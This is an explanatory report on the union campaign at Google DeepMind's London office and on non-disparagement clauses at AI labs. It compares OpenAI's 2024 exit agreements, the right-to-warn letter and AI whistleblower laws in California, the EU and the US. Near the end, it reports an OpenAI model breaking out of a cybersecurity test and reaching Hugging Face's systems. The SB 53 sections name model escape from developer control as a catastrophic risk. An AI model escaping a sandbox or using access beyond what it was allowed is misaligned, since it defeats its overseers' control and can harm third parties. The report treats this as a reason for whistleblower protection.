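Neither the committee nor the parties appear to have announced a decision to accept the application, let alone a date for a vote. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's staff would vote on a union "soon", but WIRED reported only that the organisers expected a ballot in the coming months.

The committee has probably not had time to decide whether to accept the DeepMind application. In a recent case about security and reception staff, it took 29 days to make this kind of decision, according to its *Acceptance Decision* (2026). At the same pace, it would decide around 11 December.

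Accounts also differ on how many people the unions would represent. WIRED, which saw the application, gives about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and describes them as the whole London office. The simplest explanation is that the office has 1,200 staff and the application covers 1,000 of them, though rounding or recent hiring could also account for the gap. WIRED's figure is the better estimate of how many people could vote. If the group is smaller than the office, it may exclude some researchers whose work is far from any product, and a deal between Google and the unions might not cover them.

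### How statutory recognition works

Statutory recognition is the procedure a union can use to make an employer bargain with it. The union first writes to the employer, which has ten working days to reply. Muvija M (2026) explains in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that if the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, which they can extend by agreement. DeepMind's unions have completed this stage.

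The union can then apply to the committee, which first decides whether to accept the application. It can accept only if at least 10% of the workers in the bargaining unit (the group the union wants to represent) are already members. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* notes that ministers may now reduce this threshold to as low as 2%, but Burges Salmon's *ERA reforms in depth* still gives 10% as the current figure. In a unit of 1,000, DeepMind's unions would need 100 members.

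Until April 2026, the unions would also have had to show that most of the bargaining unit was likely to support them. The earlier campaign at Google UK collected signatures for this reason, as Unite explained to staff in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. Unions that apply jointly must still show the committee that they will cooperate with each other.

If the committee accepts the application, Google and the unions must agree on the bargaining unit or let the committee decide it, which can cause delay. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, are seeking recognition through the same branch of the CWU. They could not agree with their employer about which managers to include, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation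 goes to arbitration* (2026). Google could similarly argue that its product staff work too closely with other researchers to bargain separately.

If most people in the unit are already union members, the committee can usually grant recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the staff vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. Before April 2026, the votes in favour also had to come from at least 40% of the whole unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a government notice, confirms that this rule has gone. If 300 of the 1,000 staff voted, 160 for the unions and 140 against, the unions would now win, but under the old rule they would have needed 400 votes in favour. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. The law does not require this, but a high turnout would make a winning union harder for Google to dismiss.

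A union that loses generally has to wait three years before it can apply again for substantially the same group. The process can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee did not reach its *Recognition Decision* (2026) until June 2026, when it declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. That application began under the old rules, so it is a poor guide to the unions' chances at DeepMind.

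### Prospect's agreement with Google

Google has separately agreed to let Prospect, another British union, recruit in its UK offices. Under the agreement, which Prospect announced on 2 November, the union can talk to staff in person and online and hold sessions about membership. In *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Stan (2026) reports that Prospect signed a similar deal with Meta in September.

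The agreement does not recognise Prospect or give it any right to bargain. Prospect still has to recruit enough members to seek recognition, which it hopes would give it a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Since 30 October, unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Google said it made the agreement to comply with the new law, so the agreement does not show that Google has become more willing to deal with unions (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

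The agreement should not affect the DeepMind application either. But a deal recognising Prospect for some of the same staff could block the other two unions, because the committee generally rejects an application if another union already bargains for anyone in the unit. There is no sign that Google plans such a deal.

### What Google would have to negotiate

Schedule A1 to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* sets out what a union can bargain over after it wins recognition through the committee. British law normally defines collective bargaining to include any term of employment, as well as discipline and the allocation of work. The schedule limits it to "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the parties agree to add other subjects.

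The courts have read these words fairly generously. The airline Jet2 had to recognise the pilots' union, BALPA, but accepted only a limited duty to negotiate over rosters. The union lost in the High Court but won on appeal in 2017, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). But a roster has an obvious connection with hours because it determines when a pilot works, while a promise not to criticise Google has no such connection with an engineer's hours, pay or holidays.

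The unions might try to link the non-disparagement clause to pay. They could claim an annual payment for everyone still bound by the clause, and Google would probably have to discuss that claim because it concerns pay. They could also negotiate over any rule that took bonuses or shares away from staff who criticised the company, although no account of the DeepMind contracts mentions one. Google would not have to negotiate over the ban itself in either case.

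A duty to negotiate would also leave Google free to reject every claim the unions made. If the two sides could not settle how to bargain, the committee could impose a procedure, and a court could order Google to follow it. Google would have to attend meetings and answer the unions' claims.

The organisers told Steinhorn that Google says staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. That is broadly what the law requires, except that the law also covers ordinary pay. The unions do not really dispute this. Unite tells Google staff that a recognised union can negotiate over pay, holidays and working hours, and consult the company about health and safety and redundancies. Safety consultation would give the unions a regular meeting to raise concerns, but it mainly covers dangers to the workforce, so Google could decline to discuss whether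 a Gemini model endangers the public.

### What the unions could win by agreement

Google is free to agree to discuss the clause, the right to refuse work or an ethics body. Whether it does depends on how much it needs the staff's goodwill. The organisers think it needs that goodwill badly, because researchers like them are scarce and Google worries about losing them. They also told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" in opposing the union since Liguori's resignation. But they have an interest in sounding confident, and Google's refusal to recognise the unions voluntarily suggests it does not yet feel much pressure.

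The unions may find the non-disparagement clause one of the easier things to change. Giving up the Pentagon contract would cost Google money and anger the US government, and an individual right to refuse work could disrupt its projects. Giving everyone the new recruits' terms would be a much smaller concession.

A union agreement would still have to become part of each employee's contract, because in Britain such an agreement is not usually enforceable in court by itself. It changes an employee's rights if her contract adopts the terms of union agreements, or if she and Google sign an amendment. It would not automatically help people who have already left, because they do not belong to the bargaining unit.

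### Striking over the clause

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, although she did not think a strike was close. A strike in London would probably slow work on Gemini more than it would endanger the service, since Google also has many AI staff in California.

Staff can strike lawfully even if their employer does not recognise their union, but the union must hold a proper ballot and give notice. The strike must also mainly concern a subject listed in the 1992 Act, such as terms of employment. The unions could therefore call a strike over the non-disparagement clause even though Google has no duty to bargain over it.

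A strike over military contracts would be riskier. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from showing the FA Cup final in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action in *BBC v Hearn* because the dispute was not about employment. Lord Denning suggested that the union could have brought the dispute within the law by first asking for a contract term that let staff refuse to work on such broadcasts.

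The right of refusal that DeepMind's staff want is very similar, so Denning's remark helps them. But in a 1982 case Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute merely by demanding a new contract term. A court would probably accept that an engineer who does not want to build targeting software has a real dispute about her own duties. It would be more sceptical if the unions' main aim was to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract.

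The CWU has also spoken of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Without a ballot, staff who took part would have much less protection against dismissal.

### Criticising Google through a union

Union membership may already protect some criticism that the clause forbids. An employer must not punish workers for taking part in union activities at an appropriate time, which usually means outside working hours or with the employer's consent. A contract cannot remove this protection. In *Bass Taverns v Burgess* (1995), a pub manager who was also a union representative disparaged his employer while recruiting trainees to the union. The company demoted him, but the Court of Appeal held that the law protected what he had said. A DeepMind engineer who criticised Google at a union recruitment meeting could rely on this case.

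Union officials can also criticise Google on the staff's behalf. Chadfield does not work for the company and has not signed a non-disparagement clause, so he can accuse it of "circling the ethical drain", as he did in May. This works well for general objections but less well for evidence of a particular danger. Whistleblowing law treats a union like any other outsider unless the member is getting legal advice from its lawyers, so an engineer who gave Chadfield confidential test results would have to meet the strict conditions for disclosures to the press.

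Belonging to a union would not by itself protect an engineer who issued her own public warning. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978), a union member lost his job after organising a petition about unsafe machinery. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the petition was his own activity and not the union's. Whistleblowing law might protect him today, because he complained about a specific danger.

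## How the case compares with OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also used a lifetime non-disparagement clause. In May 2024, six days after a journalist revealed the clause, OpenAI released most of the former employees who had signed it from its terms, without a strike or a court case. A month after The Washington Post's story about Google DeepMind, Google had announced no such release. The two clauses forbade much the same speech, but OpenAI put far more pressure on people to accept its version.

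### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, its equivalent of shares, which they earned gradually. Employees usually think of the units they have already earned, called vested equity, as their own property. After a few years at OpenAI, a person's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

Under the company's paperwork, a departing employee had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the vested units. A general release normally waives legal claims against an employer, so a recruit who noticed the requirement had little reason to think it would affect what she could say.

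The document she received when she resigned went much further, making her promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, quotes the wording, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm the company's reputation. Because the clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, it probably covered true statements too. Anyone who broke the promise became liable, without limit, for any damage OpenAI might suffer.

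She also had to keep the terms secret forever. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Many OpenAI employees did not know what they would face when they left.

OpenAI gave employees little time to decide whether to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes from a second article by Piper, which described two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to have them reviewed, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. It warned the other employee that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

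Most people signed. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, in which the company let staff sell their units to investors. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them, because OpenAI was privately owned and its units were not traded on a stock exchange.

If an engineer resigned from OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, the company could keep the units without going to court, and she would have to sue to get them back. Google would have to sue a former employee to enforce its clause. No account of the DeepMind contracts mentions a threat to vested equity, and Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so a former employee can sell those she owns without Google's help. OpenAI's clause was therefore probably a much stronger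 deterrent.

OpenAI's agreement may also have been weaker in law than DeepMind's. Contracts generally require each side to give something, and OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. Lawyers later told one former employee who had signed that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Google could at least argue that a DeepMind recruit received a job in return for her promise.

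### Six days in May 2024

The agreement became public after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. He said publicly that refusing to sign had cost him what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, had resigned earlier that week. People were already asking why former employees said so little, and the article gave them an explanation.

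Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

The documents in Piper's second article made this harder to believe. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, but he had himself signed a letter setting out the condition. The signatures show that the threat was formal company policy, but they do not prove that Altman knew about it, because executives sign many documents without reading them closely.

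On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and confirmed that it was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI also removed the ban from its standard exit documents.

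OpenAI's release of former employees from the clause was incomplete. Former employees compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Some emails said OpenAI was "releasing" the recipient from the clause, but others said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement required changes to be in writing and signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Google has likewise told its former staff only that it does not intend to enforce the clause.

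Another former employee found that the email permitted criticism of OpenAI but did not lift the ban on revealing the agreement. Announcing that they were free to speak would have revealed it, so they kept quiet until the company gave them permission.

The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. This is weak evidence that OpenAI left people out, because the post appeared about a week after the emails and many recipients had no reason to announce anything. But it shows how hard it is to check a private release. Google could still avoid this problem by signing a public deed that covers everyone.

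The post also raised concerns about former OpenAI staff who had moved to the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, where they might have to evaluate a company they had promised not to criticise. One commenter doubted that the clause made much difference, since officials already have good reasons not to attack companies in public.

A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought that non-disparagement agreements did less to prevent criticism than confidentiality agreements, the laboratories' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. The employee had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. If DeepMind's researchers are similar, removing the clause may produce fewer public warnings than the campaign's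 supporters hope.

OpenAI probably moved faster than Google because its threat concerned money. Every employee with vested units had a reason to object, including those who never intended to criticise the company. A DeepMind engineer with no criticism to make loses nothing by leaving the clause in her contract. Google's early assurance may also have reduced the pressure on it to do more.

### The right-to-warn letter

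Less than two weeks after OpenAI's emails, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. Six of the eleven signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there.

The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of the companies to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

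The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They said employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent employees from speaking to anyone except the companies. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws do not solve this because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not yet regulated. British law also covers some dangers that don't involve illegal conduct, but it leaves out many of the same concerns.

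The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits that people have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
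3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees take these concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified the fourth principle by accepting that employees should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one exists. They said employees should remain free to go to the public until then. They also accepted that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

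DeepMind's staff are asking for less than this, since removing the non-disparagement clause would satisfy only most of the first principle.

Liguori joined in 2023, so her contract was already in force when the letter appeared. It is unclear whether Kumar or Nanda had signed the same clause, and Google may not have used it for everyone. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a person who had left OpenAI and was under a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet wrote that they had never been under any non-disparagement agreement. They may have been mistaken, since many DeepMind employees discovered in October 2026 that they had been wrong about whether they were under one.

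### The complaint to the American financial regulator

OpenAI's critics also tried to use US securities law. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

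The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). A contract can break this rule even if the company never sues anyone. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

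Whistleblower Network News lists four alleged violations at OpenAI:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

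Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often since 2023 employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, whether the company had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced.

The SEC declined to tell Business Insider whether it had received a complaint, and it does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI since. The Information mentions the request for an investigation in a 2026 article on OpenAI's whistleblower policy but reports no result. The SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement does not show that the agreements were lawful. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses weeks before the letter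 to Gensler, so the complaint cannot explain that decision.

A similar complaint about Google would probably be harder to win. The rule applies to Alphabet, a listed company, but Google DeepMind said in a 2025 survey that its agreements explicitly leave reports to regulators unrestricted. If that is accurate, the non-disparagement clause does not stop anyone from contacting the SEC. The rule also covers only securities violations, so a warning about a dangerous model would qualify only if it involved such a violation, such as misleading investors about the danger.

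### The two clauses side by side

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On being hired |
| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Probably the job offer |
| Duration | Life | Life in older contracts; apparently until the job ends in new ones |
| Secrecy | People could not reveal that the agreement existed | No reported ban on revealing the clause |
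| Who exposed it | Kokotajlo and other former employees, through Piper's reporting | Liguori, followed by The Washington Post |
| Company's remedy | Emails to former staff, some releasing them and some promising not to enforce; clause removed from exit documents | Assurance that it does not enforce the clause against former staff; lifetime ban removed from new contracts |
| Who remained bound | People with mutual agreements, and possibly some who received no release | Everyone with an older contract, although Google says it does not enforce the ban after they leave |
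| Governing law | US state contract law, plus SEC rules | Probably English contract law, plus UK whistleblowing law |

OpenAI's secrecy rule helps explain how its clause lasted for years. No such rule has been reported at DeepMind. Any employee there could have compared contracts with a colleague, but few seem to have done so until Liguori spoke. Even without a secrecy rule, a clause can go unnoticed for a long time if people sign it on their first day and then forget it, though a forgotten clause may also deter them less.

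### DeepMind against the four principles

A year before the dispute, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published Google DeepMind's answers to a whistleblowing survey. These can be roughly compared with the letter's principles, although outsiders cannot check most of the answers.

Google does not meet the first principle, because the older contracts still forbid criticism and the new ones appear to do so during employment. The survey asked whether any agreements had non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing concerns about AI safety. Google DeepMind answered yes, but said the clauses limited only public disclosure. The company had therefore acknowledged some restriction on public warnings long before the Post's report, though few people seem to have noticed.

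The survey also included an answer for companies that had such clauses but had a written policy never to enforce them against safety disclosures. Google DeepMind did not choose it. Companies could select only one answer, so Google DeepMind may still have had such a policy, but its choice makes it less likely that the assurance of November 2026 only restated an existing written rule.

Google does much better on the second principle, anonymous reporting. It runs the anonymous Alphabet Helpline and told the Future of Life Institute that people can also take reports to an outside third party. Its policy covers former employees too, though they have fewer channels. But the letter called for a process whose anonymity people could verify, and nobody outside Google can verify the anonymity of its process without seeing how it works.

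Some evidence suggests that Google's whistleblowing system has worked poorly. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of such systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three. The study was not about DeepMind or AI risks, so it is weak evidence of how the laboratory would handle a report of a dangerous model.

Google says it lets staff take concerns to its board and to regulators, which is one of the two parts of the third principle. But it does not let current employees with the clause criticise it in public, even when they reveal no trade secrets. The right to criticise Google publicly is the part of the principle that DeepMind's staff most want. Former employees have the assurance, which is weaker than a permanent right.

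Google DeepMind's answers on the fourth principle are surprisingly generous. One survey question was whether the company's policy explicitly protected people who went to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil society groups, after internal channels had failed. The company chose the strongest answer. It also listed legal action against a whistleblower among the forms of retaliation its policy forbids.

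If the policy does protect all this, a DeepMind engineer who had reported a dangerous model internally and received no answer could take her evidence to a journalist, and Google would be breaking its own policy if it sued her under the non-disparagement clause. That would come close to meeting the letter's request.

However, OpenAI also chose the strongest answer, but added that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, which might not help someone who went to a journalist. Google DeepMind added no such note, so readers can't tell whether its policy is unusually protective or whether it answered the question loosely. Publishing the relevant paragraph would show which is true.

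### Whether other laboratories have anything similar

Liguori told Steinhorn that no other frontier laboratory has such a restrictive clause. Her claim is about the present, since OpenAI's old agreement was clearly harsher. The available evidence supports it for Google's two closest rivals, but there is little evidence about the rest of the industry.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its employment, separation and settlement agreements contained no non-disparagement clauses except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. It acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, though they allowed reports made internally or to regulators.

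Anthropic once had terms that may have been closer to DeepMind's. In the summer of 2024, after the OpenAI scandal, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements "and in some non-US employment contracts". Like DeepMind's clause, the terms in those employment contracts applied to people working outside the United States and were part of the job contract itself. McCandlish did not say how long they lasted or which countries they covered.

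McCandlish said Anthropic had recognised that its use of non-disparagement terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, even if a secrecy clause had previously prevented it. He later clarified that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and said it would continue to honour mutual ones.

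Anthropic appears to have answered in the 2025 survey that its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. That answer is probably too simple, given the mutual agreements. The question also covered confidentiality clauses, which AI companies generally need to protect their models. But there is no sign that Anthropic still asks new recruits to agree to lifetime non-disparagement clauses.

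Much less is known about other companies. xAI does not appear to have answered the survey's question about these clauses. In an earlier round, published in July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in both rounds.

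Meta, which was not among the companies that answered either round, is the most obvious challenge to Liguori's claim. Its clause bound Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had accepted money on leaving, rather than every recruit, but Meta has enforced it. Whether Meta's terms are more restrictive depends on whether one compares their wording or their use.

Published whistleblowing policies cannot fill these gaps. A policy explains how to report a concern and forbids retaliation, but the ban on criticism is usually in a private contract. AIWI also lists DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic as having no public policy. The entry for Anthropic may be out of date, because The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. In the same article, The Information reported that one unnamed company had sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's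 campaign for companies to publish their policies.

A public policy can also have weaknesses. Transformer pointed out in late 2025 that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. An engineer at OpenAI may therefore have good reason to distrust the internal process. But she can resign and criticise the company without breaking a promise, as long as she reveals no secrets and hasn't signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement. A DeepMind engineer with an older contract who did the same would still be relying on Google not to enforce its non-disparagement clause.

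## Laws written for AI workers outside the UK

California passed a law in 2025 that protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of its AI Act, and a federal bill is pending in the US Congress. These measures cover some dangers that British law might not, but they mostly protect reports to officials rather than public statements. A DeepMind researcher in London could rely on very little of them.

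| | Covers a grave risk that breaks no law? | Protects statements to the public? | Voids non-disparagement clauses? | Could a London employee rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for some staff and only for catastrophic risks | No | Only where they block a protected report | Almost certainly not |
| EU whistleblower directive | Not directly | Yes, on conditions | Only where they block a protected disclosure | She can probably use the reporting tool, but without the directive's protection |
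| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately | No | Only where they block a protected report | Probably not, even if it passes |
| White House accord | No protection reported | No protection reported | No protection reported | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law gives the most protection to "covered employees", according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*. These are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

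A covered employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, provided she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

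The engineer whose company released a model that gave instructions for a nerve agent could meet this test. So could an engineer who saw a 5% chance of a model escaping control and causing mass deaths. She would probably have a stronger case in California than in Britain, because California requires a material risk rather than a likely failure.

SB 53 would be of little help to an employee in California who objected to Google's Pentagon contract, as Liguori did in London. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

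Under California's older Labor Code, staff who are not covered employees can still report violations of the law. SB 53 makes that right more useful because it requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has ignored its framework can therefore report a breach of state law.

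Covered employees can take their evidence to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so the public may never see them. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports, without names.

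SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. This goes a little further than section 43J in Britain, which makes such a term void but does not forbid an employer to write it. Under SB 53, a contract could still ban staff from criticising the company in a newspaper, as long as it left them free to go to the authorities. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its agreements leave staff free to go to the authorities.

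Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must give whoever makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This is more demanding than a general helpline, because a manager cannot quietly set a report aside. But LawAI warns that a company might work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying.

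If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees.

### Objections to SB 53

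The law's most obvious weakness is the phrase "covered employee". LawAI says it could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few people on a safety team. An engineer outside that team who noticed a catastrophic risk might have no protection unless she could identify a legal violation. The law also excludes contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities.

LawAI also reasonably replies that staff who work on these risks are the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. It thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety. But neither point helps someone who has to decide whether to speak before a court has settled the definition.

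Critics also object to the threshold of 50 casualties. Researchers can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt, and a model that harmed hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify. A cyberattack that a human directed would not count, however large. Lawmakers said they wanted to address the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies. That aim explains the law's narrow safety duties, but it is a weaker reason to narrow whistleblower protection, because letting an employee report a smaller danger burdens a company much less than an extra safety assessment.

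The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. That is a trivial amount for a company with Google's revenue, although the employee could also sue for damages. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

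SB 53 may not apply to Google. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list relied on public information about training, so Google may already have crossed the law's threshold by then, or may have done so since.

### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive covers breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

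The directive therefore does not cover a grave risk that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave risk will often breach the Act. A company that knowingly released the nerve agent model without fixing it would probably have broken this duty. The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would not help someone who objects to those.

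Unlike the American measures, the directive protects some statements to the public. Under Article 15, a worker can go to the press if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go directly to the press if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

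Article 24 of the directive forbids employers to make workers waive these rights. Article 21 protects a worker from liability for breaking a contractual restriction if she reasonably believed that her disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive would override a non-disparagement clause in those circumstances, but not for an employee who merely thought that the race to build powerful AI was reckless.

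Workers can use an online tool, opened in November 2025, to send reports to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

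AIWI, which had given limited input on the tool's policies, called it the first channel of its kind in the world. The tool opened eight months before the directive's protection applied to these reports, so until then staff depended mainly on anonymity and the office's promise of confidentiality. Neither helps if an employer guesses who made the report. Anonymous tips often lack a detail that investigators need, but the tool has a secure inbox through which officials can ask an anonymous person questions.

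### The federal bill in the United States

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors across the United States. Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's contracts in 2024, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill covers violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

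The bill would fill a gap in existing law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because most American protections for private-sector workers cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. The bill would not require her to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties.

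She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If the company punished her, she could get her job back with double back pay and damages. But she would have no protection for telling the public.

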